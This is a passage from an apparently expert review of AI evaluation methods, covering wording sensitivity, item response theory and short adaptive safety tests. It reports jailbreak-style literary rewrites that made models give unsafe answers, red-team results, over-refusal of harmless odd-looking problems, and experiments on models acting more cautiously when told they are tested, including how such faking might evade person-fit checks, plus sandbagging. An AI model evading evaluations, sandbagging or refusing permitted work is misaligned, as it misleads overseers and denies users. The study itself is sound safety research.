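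Faghih and colleagues found the same pattern in 13 language models. Rewording the questions usually moved average accuracy by less than five points, but for up to 23 per cent of questions the most common result across all the wordings differed from the result for the original wording. On factual questions a result could be right, wrong or a refusal to guess, so that figure can include changes between a wrong answer and a refusal. Several of the highest rates came from the smallest Qwen3 models. One of them changed its result on 22 per cent of a set of factual questions but answered only 1 per cent of them correctly, so nearly all of its changes were of this kind. GPT-4.1 changed its result on 14 per cent of the same questions, but on only 3 per cent of school arithmetic problems.

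Some of this instability may have little to do with wording. Beger and colleagues found that repeating a puzzle test unchanged exposed almost as many of GPT-5.4's failures as varying it did. Faghih and colleagues tried to remove chance by making models always choose their most probable next word, as did Thakur and colleagues. But a model that is almost evenly split between two answers will then give the same answer to a particular wording every time, and nearly any change to that wording may change its answer. Evaluators should also run the original question many times at the model's normal settings to distinguish a near-even split from a real effect of wording.

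### Whether refusals survive a change of style

The most worrying results for safety tests concern refusals. In *Adversarial Humanities Benchmark*, Galisai, Cifani and colleagues (2026) had an AI system rewrite harmful requests from a standard collection in unfamiliar literary and scholarly styles while keeping their purpose. They gave 31 models both versions. Three AI judges decided whether each answer was unsafe, and human reviewers reviewed the uncertain cases.

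The models gave unsafe answers to 3.84 per cent of the original requests. For the rewritten requests, the rate was about 55 per cent overall and ranged from 36.8 to 65 per cent depending on the style. Anthropic's models had the lowest rate, at 16.7 per cent, and several other companies' models were above 65 per cent.

The 3.84 per cent may be an accurate estimate for plainly worded requests, so the sampling inference still holds. But anyone who concluded from it that the models recognise harmful requests and decline them would have been badly wrong. A test with only one wording of each request could not have exposed that mistake, however many requests it contained.

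Galisai and colleagues built their rewrites on styles that had worked in their earlier studies, so the 55 per cent is not an average over ordinary use. It is not a worst case either, because every model received the same rewrites, and a search tailored to one model could succeed more often. Newer models may resist fixed rewrites much better. *A Red-Team Study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 Models* (2026) reports that fixed disguises almost always failed against those two models, while attacks that adapted to the model's responses still sometimes succeeded.

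Galisai and colleagues conclude that the models lack a deep understanding of why they should avoid harm, but their experiment doesn't quite show this because the rewrites changed the task as well as the style. A model that helps with a disguised request may have failed to detect its harmful purpose. That failure would still be dangerous, but it would need a different fix.

Claude erred in the opposite direction when it refused scrambled mathematics problems. The problems were harmless, and Golikov and colleagues suspect that safety filters mistook them for attacks. A model that refuses whatever looks odd will do well on a test that contains only harmful requests in odd styles, so a fair test of refusals would also include harmless requests in the same styles.

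Wording seems to matter less for some other behaviours. *When Protection Overrides Consequences* (2026) tests whether models put protecting someone ahead of the consequences of a decision. None of the four models shifted reliably on 262 paraphrased questions, but the paraphrases were mild, and the paper claims robustness only to rewordings of that kind. *Beyond Social Pressure* (2026) tests whether models hold their position when challenged, and found only moderate agreement between paraphrases of the same challenge. An evaluator therefore cannot assume that wording is unimportant in one alignment test because it was unimportant in another.

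### Searching for failures automatically

Rewording a fixed set of questions finds failures only near those questions. *PROBELLM* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) describes a program that also looks for failures on other topics. An AI system starts with questions from an existing benchmark and writes new ones, using web search and code to establish the right answers. At each step, it either moves to a topic it has rarely tried or writes close variations on an earlier question.

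The program chooses which earlier question to build on by giving each candidate the score p̂ + β√(log N / n). Here n is the number of new questions the program has built on that candidate, p̂ is the share of them that the model got wrong, and N is the same count as n for the question one level up. The first term favours candidates that have often led to failures, and the second favours those that the program has hardly explored. The constant β sets the weight of the second term.

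An AI system then describes what went wrong in each failure, and the program clusters the failures by both question and description, so two questions on the same topic can fall into different clusters. The program also compares failures at the edge of a cluster with similar questions that the model got right, to find where the weakness ends.

Huang and colleagues compared the failures found by the search with those on existing benchmarks for four models. The search failures formed 10 to 19 clusters, while the benchmark failures formed only 2 to 6. For DeepSeek-V3.2, the clusters from each source contained roughly the same number of failures in total, so the search had found more variety and not just more mistakes. This only partly supports the view that AI errors are strange but structured, because the clustering program set aside 32 to 51 per cent of the failures as noise in the five models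 with published figures.

The models got between 31 and 90 per cent of the generated questions wrong, depending on the model and the benchmark. Those rates don't measure how often the models err in ordinary use, because the program was designed to find questions they would get wrong. The wrong answers are useful for building the kind of catalogue that Brown and Burton built for subtraction. Some clusters also persisted from one generation of GPT or Mistral models to the next, so an entry might stay useful after the model it came from is no longer in use.

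There are two obstacles to using this search for safety. Huang and colleagues restricted it to questions whose answers the program could verify, but whether an agent overstepped its instructions is often a matter of judgement. They also found that training a model on 150 to 200 of the discovered failures improved its results on similar questions. A developer who does this fixes real faults but can no longer use those questions as fresh evidence about the faults that remain.

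### What a fair comparison with people needs

Wording sways people too, so a model that changes its answer when a question is reworded may be making a human kind of error. In *Are Humans as Brittle as Large Language Models?* (2025), Li, Papay and Klinger asked people and models to sort texts into categories, and varied the instructions. Both people and models changed their judgements when the categories had different names or formats. Typing errors and a reversed list of categories affected models' judgements more than people's.

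Some sensitivity to wording is also reasonable. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) found that when the instructions changed, models' labels generally varied more on texts that human coders disagreed about. If a text is ambiguous, a small change in the instructions may be a good reason to choose one reading over another, so clear questions make a better test. An older study, *Evaluating the Robustness of Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2024), gave people and GPT models the same variants of letter puzzles. On the simplest ones, people's scores stayed fairly high while the models' scores fell. Those models are long out of date, but few newer studies have used the same design.

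The more damaging objection is that many perturbations change the problem. Golikov and colleagues call their rearrangements trivial for a person with pen and paper, but undoing them is still extra work, and the researchers tested only models, not people. In an example from Thakur and colleagues, the program turned a problem about the thickness of four books into a series of questions, which Phi-4 failed. As printed, the new version omits the measurements, and Phi-4 replied that it had too little information. Their list of changes includes removing content and adding ambiguity. Only other AI systems checked that the answers stayed the same. When the researchers changed which systems wrote, checked and marked the variants, the share of problems where a correct answer was lost fell from 46 per cent to as low as 34 per cent.

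Even a few faulty variants can distort a worst-case score. Faghih and colleagues had people check about 1,250 pairs of questions, and the checkers agreed that 92 to 98 per cent of the pairs had the same meaning. If 4 per cent of rewordings are faulty and each question has ten of them, about a third of the questions (1 − 0.96¹⁰) will include at least one faulty version. A model could be marked wrong on all of those questions without making a mistake. The average score would change little, since only 4 per cent of the versions are faulty. Romanou and colleagues report that 99.8 per cent of the variants they checked kept all the crucial information, which is good enough for a worst-case score over twenty versions but not over several hundred.

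To show that models are more fragile than people, researchers should give both the same variants of each question. People who have not seen the original should first confirm that the answer is unchanged. Researchers should also repeat some questions word for word to measure how often each test-taker changes its answer even when the wording stays the same. Each person should answer several versions, well separated by time or other questions. If each person sees only one version, researchers can measure how wording shifts a group's answers, but not whether an individual would contradict herself.

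### What families of variants can and cannot do

Variants are useful to an evaluator even without a comparison to humans. If a model refuses a request in one wording and helps in another, the refusal was unreliable whether or not a person would have done the same. Writing several versions of each item lets the evaluator estimate how far to trust a pass on that item. The number of versions need not be huge. In Thakur and colleagues' data, one rewording revealed 30 per cent of the problems on which any of about 13 rewordings changed a model's result, and five revealed 74 per cent. A larger set might have revealed more such problems.

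Some changes lower accuracy more than others. Turning a problem into a series of smaller questions made models lose 49 per cent of their correct answers, compared with 12 per cent for adding blank space. Faulty variants probably account for some of the 49 per cent. The changes ranked similarly from most to least harmful across models, with an average correlation of 0.77, so evaluators can use results from one model to choose which variants to try on the next.

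Variants are a poor substitute for more items, however. Romanou and colleagues split the variation in a model's results into V_item, which comes from some items being harder than others, and V_prompt, which comes from differences between variants of the same item. If an evaluator uses n random items with k variants each, the variance of the average score is V_item/n + V_prompt/(nk). For most of the open models they tested, the two parts were about equal. If each part equals V, running 100 items once each gives a variance of 0.02 V, while running five items in twenty variants each gives 0.21 V, about ten times as much. Variants are attractive mainly because they are quick to write, whereas a realistic new scenario for testing an agent can take weeks.

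Rewording a question cannot reveal a fault that none of the versions trigger. A pupil who borrows from the wrong column only in three-digit problems will get 52 − 27 right however it is worded. Similarly, a model that recognises a scenario as a test will probably recognise the reworded versions too, and may behave well in all of them. A hundred versions of AISI's hacking exercise would give a good estimate of how often a model oversteps in that exercise, but would reveal little about how it behaves when reviewing a colleague's code.

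## Item response theory and whether humans and AI systems fit one scale

Driving examiners assume that every candidate finds the same manoeuvres hard. Item response theory (IRT) expresses this kind of assumption as a formula. AI researchers now use IRT to rank models, shorten benchmarks and find faulty questions. A person's score and a model's score on the same exam mean the same thing only if the formula fits both without changing the numbers that describe each question.

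### From right answers to an ability score

The two-parameter model places each test-taker's ability θ and each item's difficulty b on a single scale. The probability of a correct answer depends on the gap between them:

P(correct) = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

When a test-taker's ability equals an item's difficulty, the probability of passing is 50 per cent. The discrimination, a, sets how fast that probability changes as the gap between ability and difficulty grows. If a is 1.5, a test-taker one unit above the item's difficulty passes 82 per cent of the time, and one who is one unit below it passes 18 per cent. If a is 0.3, the figures are 57 and 43 per cent, so the item barely separates the two test-takers. The simpler Rasch model gives every item the same discrimination.

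The scale has no natural zero, since adding 1 to every ability and every difficulty leaves the probabilities unchanged. Researchers usually set the scale by giving a reference group an average ability of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. A program then looks for the abilities and item values that best fit the table of right and wrong answers.

With those values, an examiner can predict whether a test-taker will pass items they have never seen. Someone with an ability of 1 should pass an item of difficulty 1 half the time and an item of difficulty −1 about 95 per cent of the time, if a is 1.5 for both items. This is why a driving examiner can skip an easy manoeuvre after seeing a learner do a hard one well.

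An ability estimate differs from an average score because items with high discrimination count for more. Takayama and Shimizu (2026), in *Joint Estimation of Abilities and Item Parameters for Large Language Models*, plotted ability estimates against average scores for MMLU questions on government and politics. Many models derived from Mistral's formed a separate band, so a model with the same average score as a Mistral derivative could receive a different ability estimate.

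The formula makes three assumptions. First, a single ability, or at most a few, accounts for how well test-takers do. Second, among test-takers of equal ability, answers to different items are independent. Four questions about the same passage violate this assumption, because someone who misreads the passage will probably get several wrong. Third, an item has the same difficulty and discrimination for everyone who takes the test.

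Takayama and Shimizu checked the single-ability assumption for each of MMLU's 57 subjects, using records from about 6,500 models, nearly all from an archived leaderboard of open models. In high-school psychology, the largest underlying factor accounted for 64 per cent of the variation in answers, about 13 times as much as the next. In abstract algebra, the largest factor accounted for only 26 per cent, less than twice as much as the next. On 46 of the 100 algebra questions, better models were no more likely to be right than worse ones. Many of the models may have been guessing, so the algebra result does not establish that the subject needs several abilities.

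### Where an item tells an examiner most

An item tells an examiner little if the result was predictable. Asking a professional mathematician to add 2 and 3 wastes a question, and so does asking a five-year-old to prove a theorem. In the two-parameter model, the information from one item is

I(θ) = a² × P × (1 − P)

This is largest when P is one half, which happens when the item's difficulty equals the test-taker's ability. Information adds up across items, and the standard error of the ability estimate is 1 divided by the square root of the total. The table shows how many items with a = 1.5 an examiner would need for a standard error of 0.3:

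| Gap between ability and difficulty | Information from one item | Items needed |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.56 | about 20 |
| 1 | 0.34 | about 33 |
| 2 | 0.10 | about 109 |
| 3 | 0.02 | about 454 |

Adaptive tests use this by matching the difficulty of each new item to the current estimate of the test-taker's ability. Similarly, an evaluator who only needs to know whether a model's ability is above some threshold should choose items whose difficulty is near that threshold.

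Many benchmarks have few items near the ability of the best models. *Lost in Benchmarks?* (Zhou, Huang and colleagues, 2025) estimated item values for 41,871 questions from 11 benchmarks. The hardest items rarely had a difficulty above 1.0, while the ability of DeepSeek-V3, a leading model at the time, was well above 3.0. A shortage of hard items is plausible, since strong models got most of these questions right. But the researchers estimated the item values from only 12 models, and they included four of those because they were weak. They found that the values stayed similar when they used fewer items, but they did not check whether the values changed with different models.

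### One item with two difficulties

Measurement invariance means that people and models of the same ability have the same probability of giving each answer to an item. In symbols, F(X | θ, g) = F(X | θ), where X is the answer, θ is ability, g is the group and F is the distribution of answers. An item that breaks this rule shows differential item functioning (DIF).

DIF is a difference in pass rates between test-takers of *equal* ability, so a difference in overall pass rates is not enough to show it. If 60 per cent of people and 40 per cent of models pass an item, the models may just have less ability. Suppose instead that an item with a = 1.5 has a difficulty of −1 for people and +1 for models. A person with an ability of 0 passes it 82 per cent of the time, but a model with the same ability passes it 18 per cent of the time. The physics question about a drone and a boat may be an item of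 this kind for GPT-5.2, which misread the drawing every time but did better than the students overall.

Now suppose that an examiner scores this model using item values that came from people. The result depends on how many items have shifted and in which direction:

| Items on the test (all with a = 1.5) | Share the model passes | Its true ability | Its score with human item values |
|---|---|---|---|
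| All are −1 for people and +1 for models | 18% | 0 | −2 |
| Half are −1 for people and +1 for models; half are −1 for both | 50% | 0 | −1 |
| All are 0 for people; half are −1 and half are +1 for models | 50% | 0 | 0 |

If people's abilities follow a bell curve around 0, the examiner would rank the model in the first row below about 98 per cent of people, although it is exactly average. In the second row, it would rank below about 84 per cent. On a test of dangerous capabilities, this error would make a model look safer than it is. The examiner would instead overestimate a model's ability if the items were easier for models than for people, for instance because the answers were in the training data.

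In the third row the shifts cancel out and the score is correct, but it is misleading about individual items. An examiner who used it to predict the model's pass rate on any one item would expect 50 per cent, when the actual rate is 82 per cent on some items and 18 per cent on the rest. Person-fit statistics, which measure how improbable a pattern of answers is, can catch some of these cases.

The first row also raises the harder problem of how to know that the model's true ability is 0. If every item is two units harder for models, their answers look exactly like those of less able test-takers on unchanged items, and no amount of data can separate the two explanations. Tests for DIF therefore need anchor items, which researchers assume are equally difficult for both groups. Researchers use the anchors to put both groups on one scale, then check the other items against them.

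The choice of anchors can determine the result. In the second row, a researcher who picked the unshifted items as anchors would correctly conclude that the model has an ability of 0 and that the other items are unusually hard for models. One who picked the shifted items would conclude that the model's ability is −2 and that the other items are unusually easy for models. Both accounts fit the answers equally well. To choose between them, researchers need some other reason to think that particular items work the same way for people and models.

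### What researchers have found

Sühr, Dorner and colleagues (2026), in *Position: Stop Evaluating AI with Human Tests*, argue that researchers should not treat a model's score on a human test as a measurement of a human trait unless they have checked for invariance. They give the example of a personality questionnaire item on which people rate how inventive they are. The item's loading, which plays much the same role as discrimination, measures how strongly the answers depend on open-mindedness. In a sample of 470 people the loading was 0.60, so open-mindedness explained 0.60², or 36 per cent, of the variation in answers. For GPT-4 the loading was 0.25, so open-mindedness explained only 6 per cent, and the answers depended almost as much on the factor labelled neuroticism.

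This comparison is weaker than it looks because it compares differences between people with differences between 100 runs of one model. The physics study's comparison of consistency has the same problem. Sühr and colleagues concede that treating a model as a population is disputable, and they had to leave out 18 of the 60 items because GPT-4 answered them the same way every time. The example is a good reason not to interpret those runs as a set of human personalities, but it can't show whether different models differ in open-mindedness or whether exam questions work differently for people and models.

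Studies of exam questions often find that the order of difficulty for models partly matches the order for humans, but the difficulty values do not. Zhou and colleagues, who tested simulated pupils on fraction subtraction, cite an earlier case in which the typical error was 1.90 units on items whose difficulties ranged from −2 to 2. They also cite a study of 1,031 items from a Brazilian national exam, in which ten models systematically underestimated difficulty. If every item is easier for a model by the same amount, the obvious explanation is that the model is better at the exam. The shift is evidence of differential item functioning (DIF) only if its size varies from item to item.

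Dhar, Peng and Søgaard (2026), in *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?*, tested for such differences on a larger scale, but between languages rather than between people and models. They gave about 100 open models the same school arithmetic problems in 11 languages and the same MMLU questions in seven. They used as anchors the quarter of items whose difficulty ranking changed least between languages. They then checked whether each remaining item was harder or easier than in English, after allowing for the models' weaker overall performance in some languages.

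On average, 48 per cent of the arithmetic items and 32 per cent of the MMLU items had shifted. The rates were highest for Swahili, at 63 and 69 per cent respectively. For the items that shifted, the probability of a correct answer changed by about 38 percentage points. Discrimination was even less stable than difficulty.

Some of these items may not have changed much. The test for DIF used the Rasch model, which assumes that all items have the same discrimination. If AI models are weaker in Swahili, their results will fall less on an item with low discrimination than on the others, and the Rasch analysis will wrongly show that the item became easier. Other shifts probably come from bad translations. Still, if translation can shift so many items even when the AI models stay the same, evaluators need evidence before assuming that an item keeps its difficulty when the test-taker changes from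 a person to a model.

Rankings were much less fragile. When Dhar and colleagues chose half of the arithmetic items by their difficulty in one language, such as English, those items ranked models in a different language almost as the full test did, with a typical correlation of 0.95. An evaluator who only wants to know which model is better can tolerate a good deal of DIF.

Invariance can also fail between models. Hu, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Are Benchmarks Reliable?*, counted the items on which weaker models beat stronger ones more often than chance would likely explain. On school arithmetic problems, this happened on 4 per cent of the items for six Qwen2.5 models, 9 per cent for six Qwen3 models, and 28 per cent for a mixed group of six that included Llama and GLM models. On harder competition mathematics, however, the mixed group was no more irregular than the Qwen3 models. Item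 values from one family of models may therefore be wrong for another, but not on every benchmark.

### Strange items that turn out to be broken

An item may also behave oddly because its answer key is wrong. Land and Bikel (2026), in *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, looked for such items among 20,986 questions from seven benchmarks, using the answers of 114 models. They added two numbers to the formula:

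P(correct) = c + (d − c) / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

The floor c allows for lucky guesses, and the ceiling d is the pass rate of a test-taker with unlimited ability. For each item, Land and Bikel compared how well the formula fitted with a ceiling of 1 and with a ceiling of 0. If the ceiling of 0 fits better, more capable models agree with the answer key less often, which suggests that the key is wrong.

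Among the 200 most suspicious items, 95 per cent had wrong keys, excluding questions with no clear answer. In one case, the better answer according to the key was a guide to Japanese business etiquette that said women are expected to lead meetings. A researcher who gave such items to people and models might mistake the models' correct answers for nonhuman kinds of errors because they disagreed with the human key.

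But the method assumes that the strongest models are right. If most of them misread a drawing as GPT-5.2 did, the method would flag a correct answer key as wrong. The check on the results has a similar weakness, because GPT-5.4 decided which keys were wrong by combining the judgements of several strong models. Errors that those models share would make the method look more accurate than it is. This is probably a minor problem for most items, since many of the faults are obvious once pointed out, but a person should read each flagged item before it is deleted.

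### Too few models to calibrate the items

Testing companies often estimate item values from thousands of people, while AI researchers usually have tens or hundreds of models. Takayama and Shimizu's simulations confirm that the error in item values shrinks in proportion to 1/√N, where N is the number of test-takers, so halving the error takes four times as many test-takers.

For an item with a discrimination (a) of 1.5 and a difficulty equal to the group's average ability, the standard error of the difficulty is about 1.6/√N if the abilities are already known and follow a bell curve. The standard error is then 0.03 with 3,000 people, 0.16 with 100 AI models and 0.46 with 12. The real errors are larger because researchers also have to estimate the abilities and the discrimination. In simulations in *Item Response Scaling Laws* (Truong, Tu and colleagues, 2026), the Rasch model needed at least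 64 test-takers to estimate difficulties accurately from right-or-wrong answers, and the two-parameter model needed about 128.

These figures also assume that the test-takers are independent, but AI models often aren't. Sühr and colleagues point out that one public leaderboard lists about 4,500 models, many of them built from a few originals. If 100 models came from ten families whose members all answered alike, an evaluator would effectively have ten test-takers, and the standard error would rise from 0.16 to 0.50. Land and Bikel reduced this problem by leaving out models whose answers were too similar to another model's.

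Running the same model many times shows more precisely how that model does on each item, but it doesn't add test-takers, so it doesn't show how other models would do. Truong and colleagues use the probability that a model answers correctly instead of a single right or wrong result. In their simulation, this recovered Rasch difficulties almost perfectly from two test-takers, but the simulation gave each item the same difficulty for every test-taker. Precise probabilities from two real models would not show whether the same items are hard for a third.

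The distribution of abilities in the pool also matters. Many estimation methods assume a bell curve, but a pool of models may contain a cluster of strong systems, a cluster of weak ones and little in between. In *Can We Trust Item Response Theory for AI Evaluation?*, Jiang, Kwon and colleagues (2026) simulated 18,000 conditions based on six benchmarks. Traditional methods sometimes became unworkable on very large benchmarks, while faster ones could give unreliable item values and rankings when the pool was small or its abilities were unusually distributed.

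### Separate tests or a common scale

Sühr and colleagues want researchers to stop using human tests to measure human-like traits in AI systems and to build tests for AI systems instead. They compare the current practice to putting a heart-rate monitor on a robot arm. The monitor might show a number, but the arm has no pulse, so a reading of 0 wouldn't mean it had died. In *Position: AI Evaluation Should Learn from How We Test Humans*, Zhuang, Liu and colleagues (2025) mainly recommend the methods of human testing, such as estimating the value of each item and adapting the test to the model. Researchers could use those methods to build a test for AI systems alone, so the two papers are more compatible than their titles suggest.

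The main disagreement is about whether people and AI models can share a scale. Takayama and Shimizu consider this promising, provided that researchers check for DIF, dependence between related models, and whether the test measures the same thing in both groups. In *Do great minds think alike?*, Gor, Daumé and colleagues (2024) fitted one statistical model to the quiz answers of 155 people and about 70 AI systems. They allowed for several abilities instead of one, which can explain some DIF. An item may be easier for AI systems, for example, because it depends on an ability in which they are strong. However, each extra ability means estimating more parameters from the same small pool of respondents.

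Supporters of a common scale need anchor items, a reason beyond the answers themselves to believe that those items work alike for people and models, and enough independent models to detect the shifts that matter. *Identifying Items on Which Humans and Chatbots Diverge Using Differential Item Functioning* applies item-by-item tests to human learners and six chatbots, which is the right kind of check. But six independent models would give a standard error of at least 0.65 for a typical item, so a test would usually miss a shift of a whole unit. Finding no differential item functioning with so few models is therefore weak evidence that there is none.

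People and models can share a scale even if some items are not invariant. Researchers can keep one difficulty for each invariant item and give each of the other items separate difficulties for people and models. In the second row of the earlier table, this would correct the model's score from −1 to 0. Researchers should then check that people and models with the same score do about equally well on tasks outside the test. If they don't, the common scale is of little use to an evaluator, even if it fits the answers well.

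AI-only tests avoid the comparison with people but still face the problem of invariance. Hu and colleagues' results show that the order of item difficulty can change from one group of models to another, and Sühr and colleagues accept that invariance between models "cannot be taken for granted". They also list questions that test designers must answer, including whether a model counts as an individual or a population, what a representative sample of models would be, and how to keep a test valid when new models arrive so quickly. An AI-only test would have to keep predicting the behaviour of models built after its designers calibrated it.

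AI-only tests seem better for traits such as personality, because it is unclear whether models have the human trait at all. The case for them is weaker for abilities such as solving chemistry problems, because people and models attempt the same task and an examiner can check their results in the same way. Evaluators also often want to know whether a model can do the work of a human specialist, and they cannot learn this from an AI-only scale without some further link to human performance.

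*General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (2025) proposes avoiding both kinds of calibration by rating items on what they demand of a test-taker, so that their difficulty does not depend on who took the test. This would remove the need for a large pool of models, but somebody still has to decide which demands to rate. A scheme based on the physics in the drone question would probably have rated it fairly easy, and would have left out the demand of reading the drawing, which GPT-5.2 could not do.

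## Short safety tests calibrated on AI models

Evaluators can build a short safety test using AI models' past answers instead of what people find difficult. Hundreds of models have already taken the public safety benchmarks, and their answers show which items best separate one model from another. If a new model behaves like these models, a few well-chosen items may be enough to estimate how it compares with them, even if its errors would be strange in a person.

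The records of earlier models then serve the same purpose as Brown and Burton's catalogue of subtraction bugs. They also have the same limitation, because they contain only the mistakes that earlier test-takers made.

### How an adaptive test chooses its items

Examiners have long used computers to give people adaptive tests. *Fluid Language Model Benchmarking* (2025) applied this method to tests of language models' capabilities, and *Efficient Safety Benchmarking via Item Response Theory* (Spagliardi, Silva and colleagues, 2026) extended it to safety. In the safety version, a model's "ability" is its tendency to respond safely, and an item is difficult if even fairly safe models respond to it unsafely.

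The evaluator first estimates each item's difficulty and discrimination from the pool's answers, using the two-parameter formula, and then keeps those values fixed. A new model starts with an estimated ability of 0, the average for the pool. The program picks the item that gives the most information at that ability, usually one with high discrimination and a difficulty close to 0. After a judge marks the response safe or unsafe, the program updates the ability estimate and picks the most informative of the remaining items. It stops after a set number of items.

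Suppose every item has a discrimination of 1.5 and the pool's abilities follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. If the model responds safely to an item of difficulty 0, its most probable ability rises from 0 to 0.49, so the next item should have a difficulty of about 0.5. A safe response to that second item would raise the estimate to 0.87, and an unsafe one would lower it to 0.13. The bell curve keeps one or two answers from producing an extreme estimate.

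Keeping the item values fixed assumes measurement invariance between old and new models, not between people and models.

### How much shorter a test can be

Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, collected answers from 192 models to eight safety benchmarks with 5,255 items in total. Most items test whether a model refuses harmful requests. Others test whether it answers truthfully, or whether it wrongly refuses harmless requests that look harmful. The researchers repeatedly picked three quarters of the models at random, calibrated the items on them, and tried short tests on the rest.

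On three of the benchmarks, ten adaptively chosen items estimated a model's full score with 18 to 34 per cent less error than ten random items. The adaptively chosen items also produced almost the same ranking of models as the full benchmarks, with correlations of 0.92 to 0.94. Running ten items instead of a whole benchmark cuts the cost by 97 to 99 per cent.

However, most of that saving comes from using a small sample, and much less comes from choosing the items adaptively. If error shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, an evaluator could match the ten adaptive items with about 15 to 23 random ones. The advantage of adaptive selection also shrinks as tests get longer. It was 4 to 21 per cent with 25 items, and with 50 items random selection did as well or better on five of the eight benchmarks.

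Spagliardi and colleagues found larger differences between benchmarks. The table shows how closely short tests reproduced the full ranking of models, where 1 is a perfect match. In every row but one, the number of items is the smallest they tried at which the adaptive test reached 0.90:

| Benchmark | Items in full | Items used | Adaptive | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIR-Bench 2024 | 5,694 | 6 | 0.91 | 0.73 |
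| SimpleSafety | 100 | 20 | 0.91 | 0.75 |
| Anthropic Red Team | 1,000 | 51 | 0.91 | 0.78 |
| WMDP (biology) | 1,273 | 78 | 0.90 | 0.86 |
| HarmBench | 400 | 17 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| SafetyBench | 11,435 | over 3,000 | 0.82 | 0.97 |

Six items is very few for a benchmark of 5,694, but random selection did almost as well as the adaptive test on this benchmark too once both used 38 items (0.93 against 0.94). On SafetyBench, adaptive selection did much worse than random selection.

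One likely cause is that the method tends to pick items with high estimated discrimination, and with few models, some items get high estimates by luck. Only 29 models had SafetyBench results, and ten were set aside for testing, which left 19 to calibrate more than 11,000 items. This can't be the whole explanation, because WMDP had equally few models and the adaptive test did slightly better than random there.

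Fonseca Rivera and colleagues measured this kind of luck by splitting their models into two halves. They took the 25 items with the highest discrimination in one half and estimated their discrimination again in the other. On AdvBench, a test of refusals, the items kept only 28 per cent of their discrimination. With a statistical correction that pulls extreme estimates towards ordinary values, they kept 68 per cent. In their study of different languages, Dhar and colleagues also found that choosing items by discrimination is risky. On MMLU, using both discrimination and difficulty, rather than difficulty alone, lowered the agreement with the full ranking by about 0.1.

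Difficulty seems more stable. *RIDE* (2025) calibrated 2,000 mathematics items on 35 models, and the order of difficulty barely changed when it added five more. This is weaker evidence than it appears, because the original 35 models still supplied seven eighths of the answers.

### What a single score leaves out

A short test can efficiently estimate a model's position on a scale, but the scale may measure several things at once. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues looked for the fewest underlying factors that could explain the models' results on all eight benchmarks. One factor explained 47 per cent of the variation, two explained 69 per cent and three 77 per cent. They named the three factors refusal strictness, truthfulness and contextual harm. Some statistical criteria supported including the third factor and others did not, but all of them ruled out a single "safety" factor.

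Models that did well on HarmBench, which rewards refusing harmful requests, tended to do badly on OR-Bench-Hard, which rewards answering harmless ones (the correlation was about −0.7). A model could therefore raise its score on most of these benchmarks by refusing more of everything. When the researchers reversed the OR-Bench-Hard scores before averaging all eight benchmarks, 25 random items reproduced the ranking better, with a correlation of 0.82 instead of 0.65. This helped more than any method of choosing the items, but it made the average a measure of strictness, including towards harmless requests.

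Even a single benchmark may measure several abilities. In *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"*, Stewart, Botter and colleagues (2026) analysed 81 models' results on HarmBench, which includes direct harmful requests, requests set in a longer scenario, and requests to reproduce copyrighted text. They hid a fifth of the results and tried to predict them. The best formula with one ability per model gave the true result a typical probability of about 72 per cent, compared with 77 per cent for a formula with a separate ability for each type of request. They also found a few items on which OpenAI's and Anthropic's models differed despite having the same estimated overall ability. Most of these differences disappeared when they compared models with the same ability on each type of request, though with only 21 and 11 models from the two companies, they could easily have missed some.

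This matters for a ten-item test because the program chooses items for the information they give about the overall scale. The basic method doesn't ensure that any of the ten will be about chemical weapons. A model could be strict about everything except chemistry, and the test might place it accurately on the scale but include no chemistry question, and so miss its most important weakness.

### Checking whether the answers fit

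With item values, an evaluator can also use person-fit statistics to decide whether to believe a result. Suppose a model with an ability of 1 answers two items, both with a discrimination of 1.5, whose difficulties are −2 and 2. It should pass the easy item 98.9 per cent of the time and the hard one 18.2 per cent.

| Pattern | Score | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Passes the easy item, fails the hard one | 1 out of 2 | 0.989 × 0.818 = 81% |
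| Fails the easy item, passes the hard one | 1 out of 2 | 0.011 × 0.182 = 0.2% |

Both patterns give the same score, but the second is about 400 times less probable. To compare patterns across tests, researchers often use the statistic l_z = (ℓ − E[ℓ]) / SD(ℓ), where ℓ is the logarithm of the pattern's probability, and E[ℓ] and SD(ℓ) are the mean and standard deviation of ℓ at that ability. The value of l_z is about 0.4 for the ordinary pattern and about −7.6 for the strange one. In a human exam, a very low value may mean that someone copied the answers to the hard questions.

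Fonseca Rivera and colleagues tested whether this could expose a model that behaves differently under test. They told models that they were being evaluated and should act with maximum caution, some on every item, some only in the category of harm where they were weakest, and some only when a particular phrase appeared. The researchers then flagged any run with a lower l_z than 90 per cent of the 171 ordinary models, a threshold that would also flag one ordinary model in ten.

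Person-fit caught 80 to 100 per cent of the selective cases, depending on how the instruction was phrased. It caught only 35 per cent of the runs in which the model was cautious throughout, because the model's answers looked like those of a stricter model. A 40-item test that compared the model's ability with an earlier estimate was much better at catching these runs. Together, the two checks caught 94 to 97 per cent of the runs in each group.

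Each group contained only 30 or 31 runs, so the true rates could be noticeably lower. False alarms are also a serious problem if faking is rare. If 10 models in 1,000 are faking, and the checks catch 95 per cent of them but also flag 10 per cent of the honest models, they will flag 9 or 10 models that are faking and about 99 that are not. A flag is therefore a good reason to examine a model more closely, but it is poor evidence that the model is faking.

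A model that chooses to fake its answers may be harder to catch than one following a simple instruction to do so. The item values are meant to be public, so a model that knew them could imitate the answers of a stricter model. The ability check would then need an honest earlier result for comparison, and there would be none if the model had recognised every previous test as well. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues accept that their experiments do not show the checks would catch a model trained to evade them.

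These checks also define "normal" by comparison with other models. If every model in the pool misreads a certain type of drawing, the formula treats those items as difficult, and the check doesn't flag a new model that misreads them. Person-fit can therefore detect a model that is unusual among models, but not a weakness they all share. It could even flag a model for fixing that weakness, if it still failed items that the others usually get right.

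### Faking a low score

The models in that experiment were pretending to be safer than they are. To appear safer on a dangerous-capability evaluation, a model would have to pretend to be less able, which researchers call sandbagging. Psychologists have a simple way to test for this in people, using questions with two options. Someone who doesn't know the answers to 100 such questions will get about 50 right by guessing, and has about a 0.2 per cent chance of getting 35 or fewer. A person who scores that low almost certainly knows many of the answers and is avoiding them.

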